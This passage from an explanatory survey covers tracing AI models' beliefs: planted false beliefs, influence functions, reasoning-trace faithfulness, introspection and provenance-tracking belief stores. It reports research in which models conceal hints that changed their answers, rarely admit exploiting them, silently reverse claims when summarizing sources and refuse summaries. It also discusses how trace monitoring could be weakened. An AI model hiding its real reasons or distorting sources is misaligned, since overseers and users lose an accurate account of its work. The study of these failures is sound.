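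Blatant falsehoods took hold less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Ordinary truth probes classed most planted claims as true, including claims that were planted through prompts and that the model abandoned under pressure. A probe trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from truths detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues caution that this probe may have been detecting some peculiarity of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

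A plausible planted belief can therefore behave much like one the model acquired naturally, but its origin is known, so it is a good test of a tracing method. An auditor can train one copy of a model with the synthetic documents and another without them, confirm that only the first believes cakes bake at 450°F, and use the method to look for the cause of the difference. The method fails if it returns old cookery pages that recommend 350°F, though an auditor who didn't know the belief's origin might have accepted those pages as a reasonable answer.

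Experiments so far have tested the two halves separately. Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply models held planted beliefs but did not try to trace them, while Yu and colleagues traced planted facts but used at most 50 documents for each, far fewer than 40,000. A good result would still leave some doubt about natural beliefs. Planted documents appear together late in training and all support one claim, whereas most natural beliefs come from text spread throughout training and mixed with contrary evidence.

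### Why a well-supported belief may have no short lineage

People who ask where a belief came from usually hope for a short list of sources. For a belief that thousands of documents support, there may be no such list, even if the tracing method is perfect. Imagine that a model would give a claim log-odds of −5 with no relevant documents, and that each of 10,000 documents adds 0.001. The total is then +5, a probability of about 99.3%. Removing documents would have the following effect:

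| Documents removed | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 99.33% |
| Any one | 99.33% |
| Any 100 | 99.26% |
| Any 5,000 | 50.00% |
| All 10,000 | 0.67% |

If a model learned a belief from many documents that contributed equally, removing any one of them would make almost no difference, and a list of the top 100 would be arbitrary. In real training, what a model learns from one document depends on what it has already learned, but measured influence is also spread across many documents. Grosse and colleagues examined influence scores for eight prompts, on a scale where 1 means that adding one copy of a document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples collectively. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of documents accounted for between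 12% and 52% of the positive influence, but they scanned millions of documents, so that 1% was still tens of thousands.

Some of a model's beliefs may not be stated in any training document. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues (2025) in which models recalled facts linking two things that the training data never mentioned together. Christoph and colleagues attributed this partly to what the models had learned from related facts.

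Asking about groups of documents is more useful. Suppose a model believes that the supplement prevents colds because thousands of websites copied one press release from its manufacturer. Removing a single copy would change nothing, and an influence function might give every copy a score near zero. If an auditor could identify all the copies and retrain the model without them, a large fall in the model's credence would show that the belief rested on the manufacturer's press release. The auditor would need records of where each document came from and the means to retrain the model. Sindlinger and colleagues could run such experiments because their models were small. For a leading commercial model, an auditor could check only a few suspected sources this way.

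## Is a model's written reasoning a true account of how it reached its answer?

An auditor who can't retrain a model or draw an attribution graph can still read its reasoning trace, the text that many current models write while working towards an answer. A trace is good evidence of causes only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to its reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was plausible but unfaithful. Unlike that account, a trace comes before the answer and may have helped to produce it.

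*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject. They must also be causally relevant, so that reversing a step would change the answer. Finally, the trace must be complete, meaning that it includes the factors that mattered. In the drug question, correct pharmacology would be sound even if the user's suggestion of option B alone had determined the answer. Researchers test for completeness by planting a hint, and for causal relevance by altering the trace.

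### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Reasoning models are those that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
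3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace from the second run acknowledges the hint.

When a hint changes a model's answers, the faithfulness rate is the share of those changed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 25%.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). As Barez and colleagues describe the experiment, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models justified their wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is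 overstated*, this result ruled out the simple view that the question shapes the written reasoning and the written reasoning alone determines the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. According to Young, Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned using them in fewer than 2% of cases.

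These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints significantly more often than other models. Barez and colleagues give its figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not one.

### Why the rates differ so much

Young's faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and parameter count hardly predicted them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, while two other studies put it at 39% and 59%. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

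The choice of judge matters as much as the choice of hint. Young graded the same 10,276 switches in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other first searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
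|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint ranks second from the bottom by one method and first by the other, probably because traces often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Young did not compare either method with human judgments, so the table doesn't show which is more accurate. The stricter question is still the relevant one for an auditor, because a passing mention of the professor doesn't show that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

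The final answer leaves out much of what the trace records. A rough word search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers, so someone who read only the answers would have seen no sign that the model had detected the hints.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models sometimes answered "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and gave reasoning for each answer. At least one argument must be wrong, and a habit of saying yes would explain the two answers better than either argument does.

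### Altering the trace

Lanham and colleagues took the other approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, then let the model answer from the altered text. Suppose a trace about the drug includes the step "the kidneys clear this drug". They would change "kidneys" to "liver" and see whether the model still answered B. If the answer changes, the model was using that step.

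Answers depended on the reasoning trace far more in some tasks than in others. A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its traces more than smaller or larger models in the same family did.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have settled on B before it wrote anything, or it may have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of the square root of 144, which a model can recall, calculate or recognize from similar problems. If someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still reach 12 by another route. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined the 2023 finding about size. As its title suggests, the test likely mistakes ability for unfaithfulness, because a model that can answer without a trace will keep its answer when the trace is removed.

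Hint tests and alteration tests can also give conflicting results for the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied both to three small models. At least 80% of the traces were unfaithful by the hint test. They then made the model forget one reasoning step at a time from those traces. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

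Both results can be right. A professor's opinion may lead a model to write a pharmacological argument for B, and that argument may then lead it to answer B. The trace then affects the answer but omits the opinion that shaped the argument. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness and argue that it differs from unfaithfulness, because no short text could describe everything a network computes. The distinction is reasonable, but it does little to help an auditor who wants to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer.

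Their main evidence for incompleteness also promises more than it delivers. They measured the chance that at least one of several traces for the same question mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 traces, it reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B, though it stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the rest, the chance for 16 traces would be

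1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

An auditor investigating a real decision has only one trace, so the 13% figure is the relevant one. Extra traces hardly helped when the hints were in metadata or visual markings.

### The case against treating traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning traces are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the trace would look for the fault in the wrong place.

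They argue that traces are insufficient, citing the hint studies and cases where the text contradicts the result. In one case, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction. A reader who followed the written steps would have got the wrong answer, so some unwritten computation must have supplied the right one.

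Some researchers attribute inaccurate written reasoning to the way these networks work. A model processes many pieces of information in parallel, while text presents one step at a time, so a single narrative can describe at most one of several causes acting at once. In some experiments, models also solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, so some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from the extra computation and not from what the words mean.

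The paper gives less space to the claim that traces are unnecessary. Its proposals imply that they are unnecessary because researchers can investigate causes by changing a model's internal activity and observing what happens to the answer. Barez and colleagues don't want developers to abandon traces. They accept that a textbook explanation can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model reached it by another route. An auditor could use such a trace as support for the diagnosis, but not as reliable evidence of how the model reached it.

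The argument against sufficiency is convincing, but most of the hints it relies on were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. The results may differ when the model has to write out its reasoning.

### When the model needs the written steps

In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for using traces as evidence. They come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several research institutes. Bengio signed both this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

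Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's tendency to write down its reasoning from its need to do so. The need comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer cannot return to an early one unless the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text. People may not be able to understand that text, but models learn from human language in pre-training and by default use words much as people do.

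METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this argument. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave a model clues to mathematics questions that it had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles. METR also asked the model to solve each clue without written reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring such reasoning if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. For the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's work, the probability was at least 99%.

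METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness, requiring a trace either to show every major step or to acknowledge the clue. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A model might write that the numbers came from a dream, then multiply 8 by 2, add 7 and answer 23. Its trace gives a false source for the numbers, but it counts as faithful under this definition because it contains the whole calculation.

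Across 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three traces that plausibly did neither. A second model, which saw the question and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used the clue. It did almost as well on clues that the first model could solve without written reasoning, although many of those traces were unfaithful by the strict standard. A trace can therefore contain signs that the model used a clue even when it doesn't say so.

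The detector also flagged 3.8% of runs that had used no clue. That rate matters little in a test where many runs use clues, but it is a problem in an audit where the behaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would correctly flag about 99 runs and wrongly flag about 376, so only about one flag in five would be right. METR's prompts also pushed the models to rely on clues, because the models otherwise ignored many of them. The results cover three models from 2025 and apply to behaviour that needs extended reasoning, which agreeing with a user about a drug does not.

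Work by Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), shows that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An auditor therefore can't assume that every step in a long trace contributed to the result.

### How training could make traces less informative

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. When developers reward only correct final answers, they put no direct pressure on the trace except to help produce those answers. More training of this kind could still move traces away from readable English, since the reward doesn't depend on whether people can follow them. Rewarding a trace for its style or for looking acceptable is riskier, because the text may then reflect the model's decisions less closely. Rewarding the polished answers that raters see can indirectly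 put some of the same pressure on the trace, since the same parameters generate both.

New designs could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning. Researchers have built models that carry out many steps of reasoning internally, without putting them into words. Ordinary models may also become able to do harder tasks without writing out the steps, so fewer tasks would leave a record.

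Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how informative their models' traces are, publish the results and consider them when choosing a design or a version to release. They don't ask developers to protect traces unconditionally, because supervising the reasoning might sometimes make a model safer. Anthropic (2025) added a note to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. Auditors who use a model's traces as evidence need to know whether the developer trained on its chain of thought, and they can't learn this from the traces.

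### When a source contradicts the model

Asking a model to reason in writing can also change its answer. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They call a summary faithful if it reports what the source claims, with or without a separate note of disagreement, which is different from the faithfulness of a trace. Faithful summaries matter for tracing beliefs to their origins because a model that silently corrects its sources leaves a false record of what they contained.

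The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents. Each pair used the same text, presented as the findings of a large study, with two opposite claims inserted. One document might conclude that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. Each model summarized both documents, once directly and once after written reasoning. The table gives the share of summaries that kept to the source:

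| Model | Written reasoning | Source agrees with the model | Source contradicts the model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| | Yes | 95.0% | 54.3% | 40.7 |
| Tulu-3 70B | No | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| | Yes | 95.4% | 68.9% | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | No | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| | Yes | 98.3% | 77.2% | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |
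| | Yes | 42.4% | 10.3% | 32.1 |

The gap is the difference between two rates. With written reasoning, Llama departed from 45.7% of the sources that contradicted it and 5% of those that agreed with it, a gap of 40.7 points. The gap can stay nearly constant even when a model's behavior changes a lot. Claude Sonnet's stayed at about 32 points while the share of contradicting sources it reported as written fell from two thirds to a tenth. It often treated the documents as parody or thought experiments, including many whose claims were correct.

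The effect of written reasoning evidently depends on the model and the document. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that it worsens the problem. It widened the gap in 17 of the 22 model versions they tested, sometimes by less than a point, but narrowed it in four versions of Tulu-3. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, models departed from the source in 37 to 46% of direct summaries and 17 to 42% of summaries with written reasoning.

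Some departures are not deceptive, because the measure also counts an open refusal to summarize as a failure. Without written reasoning, Claude Sonnet refused to summarize 46.6% of the contradicting documents on health, science and social groups. Tulu-3 more often reversed the claim without warning. Its 70-billion-parameter version did this to 6.2% of such documents after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after preference training. When the researchers repeated the preference training of a smaller model with accurate summaries marked as preferred, its overall gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. The content of the preference data therefore accounts for a good part of the problem.

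In 65% of Claude Sonnet's traces for contradicting sources, the model argued that the document was misinformation or untrustworthy. Zahraei and colleagues consider this dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. But an auditor who had both the original instruction and the trace could see that the model had replaced a request for a summary with a judgment of the source. GPT-4o's traces were less helpful. In 13% of them, the model discussed things like structure and style, then changed the claim without having mentioned it. When a model committed in its trace to reporting the source accurately, it almost always did so in the summary.

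### Can a model observe its own activity?

A model's written reasoning would be more credible if the model had some access to its internal states. To test for this, researchers find a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, add it to the model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. Because they chose the concept, they know the right answer, which they never do when a model explains an ordinary decision.

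*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers have inserted. When the concept was "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and identified it. An inserted concept also affects what a model writes, so a model could guess the insertion from its own words, but Claude reported it before its output contained any clue. Other models did this less often. Even in successful cases, according to the paper, the model may have invented everything in its report beyond the detection and the name of the concept.

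Such experiments need careful controls. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), the model is told that half the trials contain an insertion, so a model that always claimed to notice one would be right half the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) grades whether a model notices an insertion separately from whether it names the inserted concept. If the concept is "bread" and the model denies noticing anything but says it is having its usual thoughts about bread, the graders count a failure, because the insertion has affected what the model says without the model recognizing it.

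Whether a model reports an inserted concept can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of a conversation. When asked, the model reported only 0.3% of the insertions, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting them, which weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%. So when a model denies that something influenced it, the denial is weak evidence.

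Naming the concept was harder than noticing it. The Qwen model's reports carried 1.05 bits of information, while perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if all nine possible concepts were equally common. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the more sceptical view that a model may register that something has happened without having access to what it was. Either way, recognizing one artificial disturbance is much simpler than identifying which of many ordinary influences led to an answer.

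### Which audit claims a trace can support

If the model in the drug case wrote, "The user thinks it is B, and I'm not sure, so I'll go with B," that would be good evidence that the suggestion affected the answer. The auditor could confirm this by rerunning the question without the suggestion.

A trace that doesn't mention the suggestion is much weaker evidence that it had no effect. Assume that the auditor starts with a 50% credence that the suggestion changed the answer, and that a trace never mentions an influence that was absent. If the model acknowledges 25% of such influences, a silent trace lowers the credence only to

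0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43.

If it acknowledges 90%, the credence falls to about 0.09. The auditor would need to know the acknowledgment rate for this model and this kind of influence, and Young's results show how much the rate depends on both.

On a hard problem, an auditor can go further and claim that the model used its written steps. This requires evidence that the model fails when it can't write out its reasoning, and that changing an important step changes the answer. Even then, something the model didn't mention could have influenced the reasoning, as the professor's opinion can.

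All of these claims require the original trace. Some developers show users only a summary, which may omit the relevant sentence. Rerunning the model doesn't replace the original trace, because the model may reason differently the second time. If it first answered without written reasoning, asking it to reason may lead to a different decision, as happened when Llama summarized sources that contradicted it.

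## Can a system attach a checkable source and justification to every claim?

Developers can keep a model's beliefs outside the network, in a record that ordinary software maintains, instead of relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. Each entry holds a claim, its source and what supports it. The software can revise the entry when its support changes, and an auditor can read it without interpreting activations. The audit trail that Marchal and colleagues ask for would be a record of this kind, and the idea of keeping such records is much older than language models.

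### Truth maintenance systems

In the late 1970s, Jon Doyle designed a program called a truth maintenance system, and he published the standard account of it in 1979. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes it as an independent module that maintained beliefs for problem-solving programs. The problem solver sends the module each conclusion it draws, with a justification that lists the beliefs supporting that conclusion. The module then computes which beliefs currently have support. Doyle called these "in" and the rest "out".

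Suppose a hospital program has made these entries about a patient:

| | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory reported normal kidney function | Premise (the report) |
| 2 | The patient's kidneys work normally | 1, unless there is evidence that the report is wrong |
| 3 | 40 mg is safe for people whose kidneys work normally | Premise (the guideline) |
| 4 | 40 mg is safe for this patient | 2 and 3 |
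| 5 | The pharmacy can prepare 40 mg | 4 |

The laboratory then withdraws the report because it had mixed up two samples. Belief 2 loses its support and goes out, and so do beliefs 4 and 5. Belief 3 stays in because the guideline did not depend on the report. The recorded justifications show which decisions relied on the laboratory, so people don't have to keep track of them from memory.

"Out" means that the program no longer has a reason to call the dose safe, not that it has found the dose to be dangerous. If a second blood test had also shown normal kidneys, belief 2 would have had two justifications, so losing one would not have made it "out".

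The module also has to prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. For example, a pharmacist might approve the dose because of belief 4, and someone might later enter that approval as a further justification for belief 4. Once the report was gone, the system would hold the approval and the belief only because of each other. Doyle's algorithm rules this out by requiring every belief to have a chain of support that ends in premises.

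If the patient reacts badly to 40 mg, the program can follow the justifications backwards to find the assumptions behind belief 4, then reconsider only those assumptions. Doyle (1977) reported in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* that this was a vast improvement on earlier ways of recovering from a contradiction.

A truth maintenance system (TMS) records the justifications for beliefs but, despite its name, does not check whether anything is true. In *An Assumption-Based TMS*, Johan de Kleer describes a problem solver that draws the inferences and a TMS that records them. If the problem solver gave a poor justification for a belief, such as a horoscope, the TMS would still label the belief as believed. Doyle (1983) came to prefer the term "reason maintenance", which he called "a less deceptive name".

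### Storing how much evidence there is

Doyle's beliefs are either in or out, whereas most medical evidence comes in degrees. A record could store a credence with each claim, but the credence alone leaves out how much evidence is behind it. Suppose 3 of 4 patients have tolerated a new dose, or 30 of 40. A system that sets its credence to the share who tolerated it would have a credence of 0.75 in both cases that the next patient will too. The difference appears only when something changes:

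| | 3 of 4 patients | 30 of 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One more patient cannot tolerate the dose | 3/5 = 0.60 | 30/41 ≈ 0.73 |
| A hospital withdraws its reports on two patients who could | 1/2 = 0.50 | 28/38 ≈ 0.74 |

A system that stored only the 0.75 couldn't calculate either of the lower rows. Both require the counts, and the last also requires a record of which hospital supplied each observation. As with the testimony about the supplement, copies of one patient's story should count only once.

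### Wording that depends on where a claim came from

In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a belief store around a language model without changing the model. Each entry consists of a subject, an attribute and a value (Australia, capital, Canberra), together with a confidence and a provenance. The software assigns the provenance according to where the claim came from: the model's parameters, a collection of documents, a rule that derives one fact from another, or the user. Because the model doesn't assign this label, it can't mislabel a claim from its parameters as one retrieved from a document.

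The confidence is the lower of two measurements. One is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The other is the share of eight further answers, sampled with some randomness, that agree with the original. A fixed table then determines the wording:

| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's parameters | Declines to answer | Heavy hedge | Plain statement |
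| Documents | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Plain statement |
| Derived by a rule | Declines to answer | Heavy hedge | Light hedge |
| User | Heavy hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |

This design labels the origin of every claim but attaches a checkable source only to some. If a claim is labeled as coming from the model's parameters, an auditor has no source to check and would have to trace the claim to the training data, which is difficult.

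When a user corrects a stored belief, the system accepts the correction only if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or its documents support the user. Suppose it believes with 0.9 confidence that Australia's capital is Canberra, and a user insists on Sydney. If no document supports Sydney, the system keeps Canberra and logs the refusal. If its confidence had been 0.6, it would have switched to Sydney, even if one of its documents said Canberra. If it had no stored answer, it would have accepted Sydney automatically.

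The system stores every accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold for resisting change. If the user later realizes the mistake and says Canberra, the system will reject the correction unless a document supports it. The false answer is now harder to change than the true one was, even though its only support is one person's word. Storing the amount of evidence would help, since a single remark would then count as one observation.

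Cochinescu tested the design with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, in 120 simulated conversations about the capitals and continents of 60 countries. Half of the users' statements and corrections were false. The system passed three of the seven checks that Cochinescu had set in advance:

- **Admissions of error.** The software acknowledges a mistake only when the log contains a matching change, and all 42 acknowledgments had one. The design guarantees this result, so it shows only that the software worked. Even so, 10 of the 31 acknowledgments that the user could read retracted an answer the system had not given in that conversation.
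- **Corrections.** The system accepted 87.5% of true corrections and 42.0% of false ones. Many of these concerned claims it had not stored, which it accepts automatically. Where it already held a different belief, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. It therefore resisted most falsehoods, but also refused more than half of the true corrections, partly because its documents covered only 34 of the countries.
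- **Accuracy.** When the system answered, it was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a version that stated everything plainly. It stated falsehoods plainly in 1.8% of cases, down from 8.7%, but it answered fewer questions (83.3%, down from 92.5%).

Provenance contributed little to that fall in confident falsehoods. A version that set its wording by confidence alone had a rate of about 3.0%, and the 1.2-point difference was less than the required 2. The table also made the system too cautious, since lightly hedged answers, nearly all of them derived by a rule, were right 96.8% of the time.

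The choice of confidence measure mattered more. Cochinescu compared correct and incorrect answers in pairs, counting ties as half. With token probability as the only measure, the correct answer had the more confident wording 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. For example, the model gave one out-of-date capital an average token probability of 0.94. With agreement between sampled answers, the figure was 66%. But all 120 conversations reuse the same 60 facts, and when Cochinescu allowed for this, the plausible range around 66% was 45% to 89%. A much larger set of facts would be needed to show that the wording tracks accuracy at all.

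*Beyond Prediction* (Wright, 2025) proposes a more ambitious store. The system would accept a claim once its probability passed a threshold such as 0.95, and would keep a chain of justifications for it. It would also accept everything that follows from its beliefs, reject any contradiction, and preserve its history on a blockchain, a tamper-evident log. These rules can conflict. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so the system would accept that each one will lose. That contradicts its belief that one will win. Wright leaves implementation to future work, so there is no evidence of how the design would perform.

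### Testing evidence by removing it

A citation may not support the claim beside it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, test for this in "audited reasoning traces". A model writes its reasoning in steps, each with a claim, the passages it cites and, optionally, a confidence level. A second model, the checker, estimates the probability that the available text supports the claim. The software then replaces the cited passages with "REDACTED", and the checker estimates the probability again.

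The test compares the change in the checker's estimate with the confidence that the step claims. It measures the distance between two probabilities p and q in bits:

D(p‖q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let o be the confidence claimed for a step, and let p₀ and p₁ be the checker's estimates without and with the evidence. The step then requires D(o‖p₀) bits of information, and the evidence provides D(p₁‖p₀) bits, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

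Suppose a step cites the laboratory report and claims with 95% confidence that the patient's kidneys work normally. The checker gives this 50% without the report and 70% with it. Then

bits needed = 0.95 · log₂(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.71,

bits supplied = 0.70 · log₂(0.70/0.50) + 0.30 · log₂(0.30/0.50) ≈ 0.12.

The report provides only about a sixth of the evidence needed to support the claim, so the test flags the step. The citation is relevant but justifies only 70% confidence, so the model should either make a weaker claim or find more evidence.

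The formula has two weaknesses. First, it ignores whether a report raises or lowers the checker's estimate, so a report that lowered the estimate from 50% to 3% would supply 0.81 bits and pass, even though it nearly refutes the claim. Karim and colleagues' design guards against this by having the checker also label each step as supported, contradicted or neither. Second, a checker may give the claim a high probability even without the report. If that probability were 95%, the step would need no bits, and an irrelevant citation would pass.

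Answers are more often correct when their traces pass the test. In an artificial task, Mistral-7B had to recall a value from about 2,000 tokens earlier. Its answers were correct 99.5% of the time when the trace passed and 63.7% of the time when the test flagged it. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading-comprehension questions, the figures were 83.3% when the trace passed and 61.5% when it was flagged. Only about a fifth of those traces passed, and most of the flagged answers were still correct, so a flag is a reason to check an answer again but doesn't show that it is wrong.

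Sound steps can also lead to a wrong answer. When Karim and colleagues had a model count the r's in "strawberry", it tracked the letters correctly, but after a long trace it gave a total of 6. Their auditing design therefore uses a separate procedure, instead of the model, to derive the final answer from the verified steps.

The removal test measures how a passage affects the checker, which may differ from how it affected the model that wrote the step. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could decide first and find its citations afterwards. An auditor would have to remove the report from the original model's prompt and rerun the model to examine that possibility.

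### Semantic laundering

AI agents, which are models that act by using tools, can also record a guess as an observation. Many store whatever a tool returns as a fact about the world. This is reasonable for a thermometer or a database of test results, but developers also package language models as tools, with names like "risk expert". Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, give the example of an expert tool that returns "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin", a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The agent stores it as an observation and can then assert the diagnosis without qualification, although nobody has examined the patient in the meantime.

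Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim gains authority by passing through a trusted interface. For example, if an agent prescribes amoxicillin because an expert tool recommended it, an auditor who asks why would learn only that the tool recommended it. The same thing happens when a second model reviews the first model's claim and the system marks the claim "validated", even though the review added another opinion but no new facts about the patient.

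Their remedy is to label every tool as one of three kinds. Observers, such as sensors and databases, supply observations of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system should never store as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar also prove that circular justification is unavoidable under three assumptions: the system treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements written by models influence how firmly it asserts other statements. These assumptions nearly contain the conclusion, and the paper has no experiments, so the theorem is most useful as a description of a common design fault.

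A diagnostic model that was right in 95% of 10,000 test cases provides evidence about the next patient, even though it is a generator, so the argument that better models can't reduce the problem goes too far. The system could store "the model diagnosed pneumonia" as an observation, together with the model's accuracy, and treat "the patient has pneumonia" as an inference. LawZero makes the same separation when it records that Ptolemy wrote a sentence without recording the sentence as true. Labels on tools can also make a source look more reliable than it is, since a database counts as an observer even if somebody filled it with a model's guesses.

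Cochinescu's store has a mild form of the fault. When it accepts a user's correction, it keeps the label "user", so the wording stays hedged, but it raises the confidence to 0.85 regardless of the user's evidence.

### What a formal proof establishes

Mathematics allows the most complete justifications. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, want AI systems to supply evidence that a sceptic can check without trusting the model. In their first example, a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime, and keeps asking for better evidence than "yes". The model eventually produces a Pratt certificate, which relies on the following rule. A number N is prime if there is a number a such that

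- a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and
- a^((N−1)/p) does not, for any prime p that divides N − 1.

The certificate for N = 7 uses a = 3. N − 1 is 6, or 2 × 3. Dividing 3⁶ = 729 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3³ = 27 leaves 6 and 3² = 9 leaves 2, so 7 is prime. For the larger number, N − 1 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and the model supplied a = 46,305,020. Checking it takes five calculations of the same kind, far less work than trying every possible divisor.

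A sceptic might still doubt the rule, so the model wrote the proof in Lean, including the theorems behind the rule. Lean is a language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

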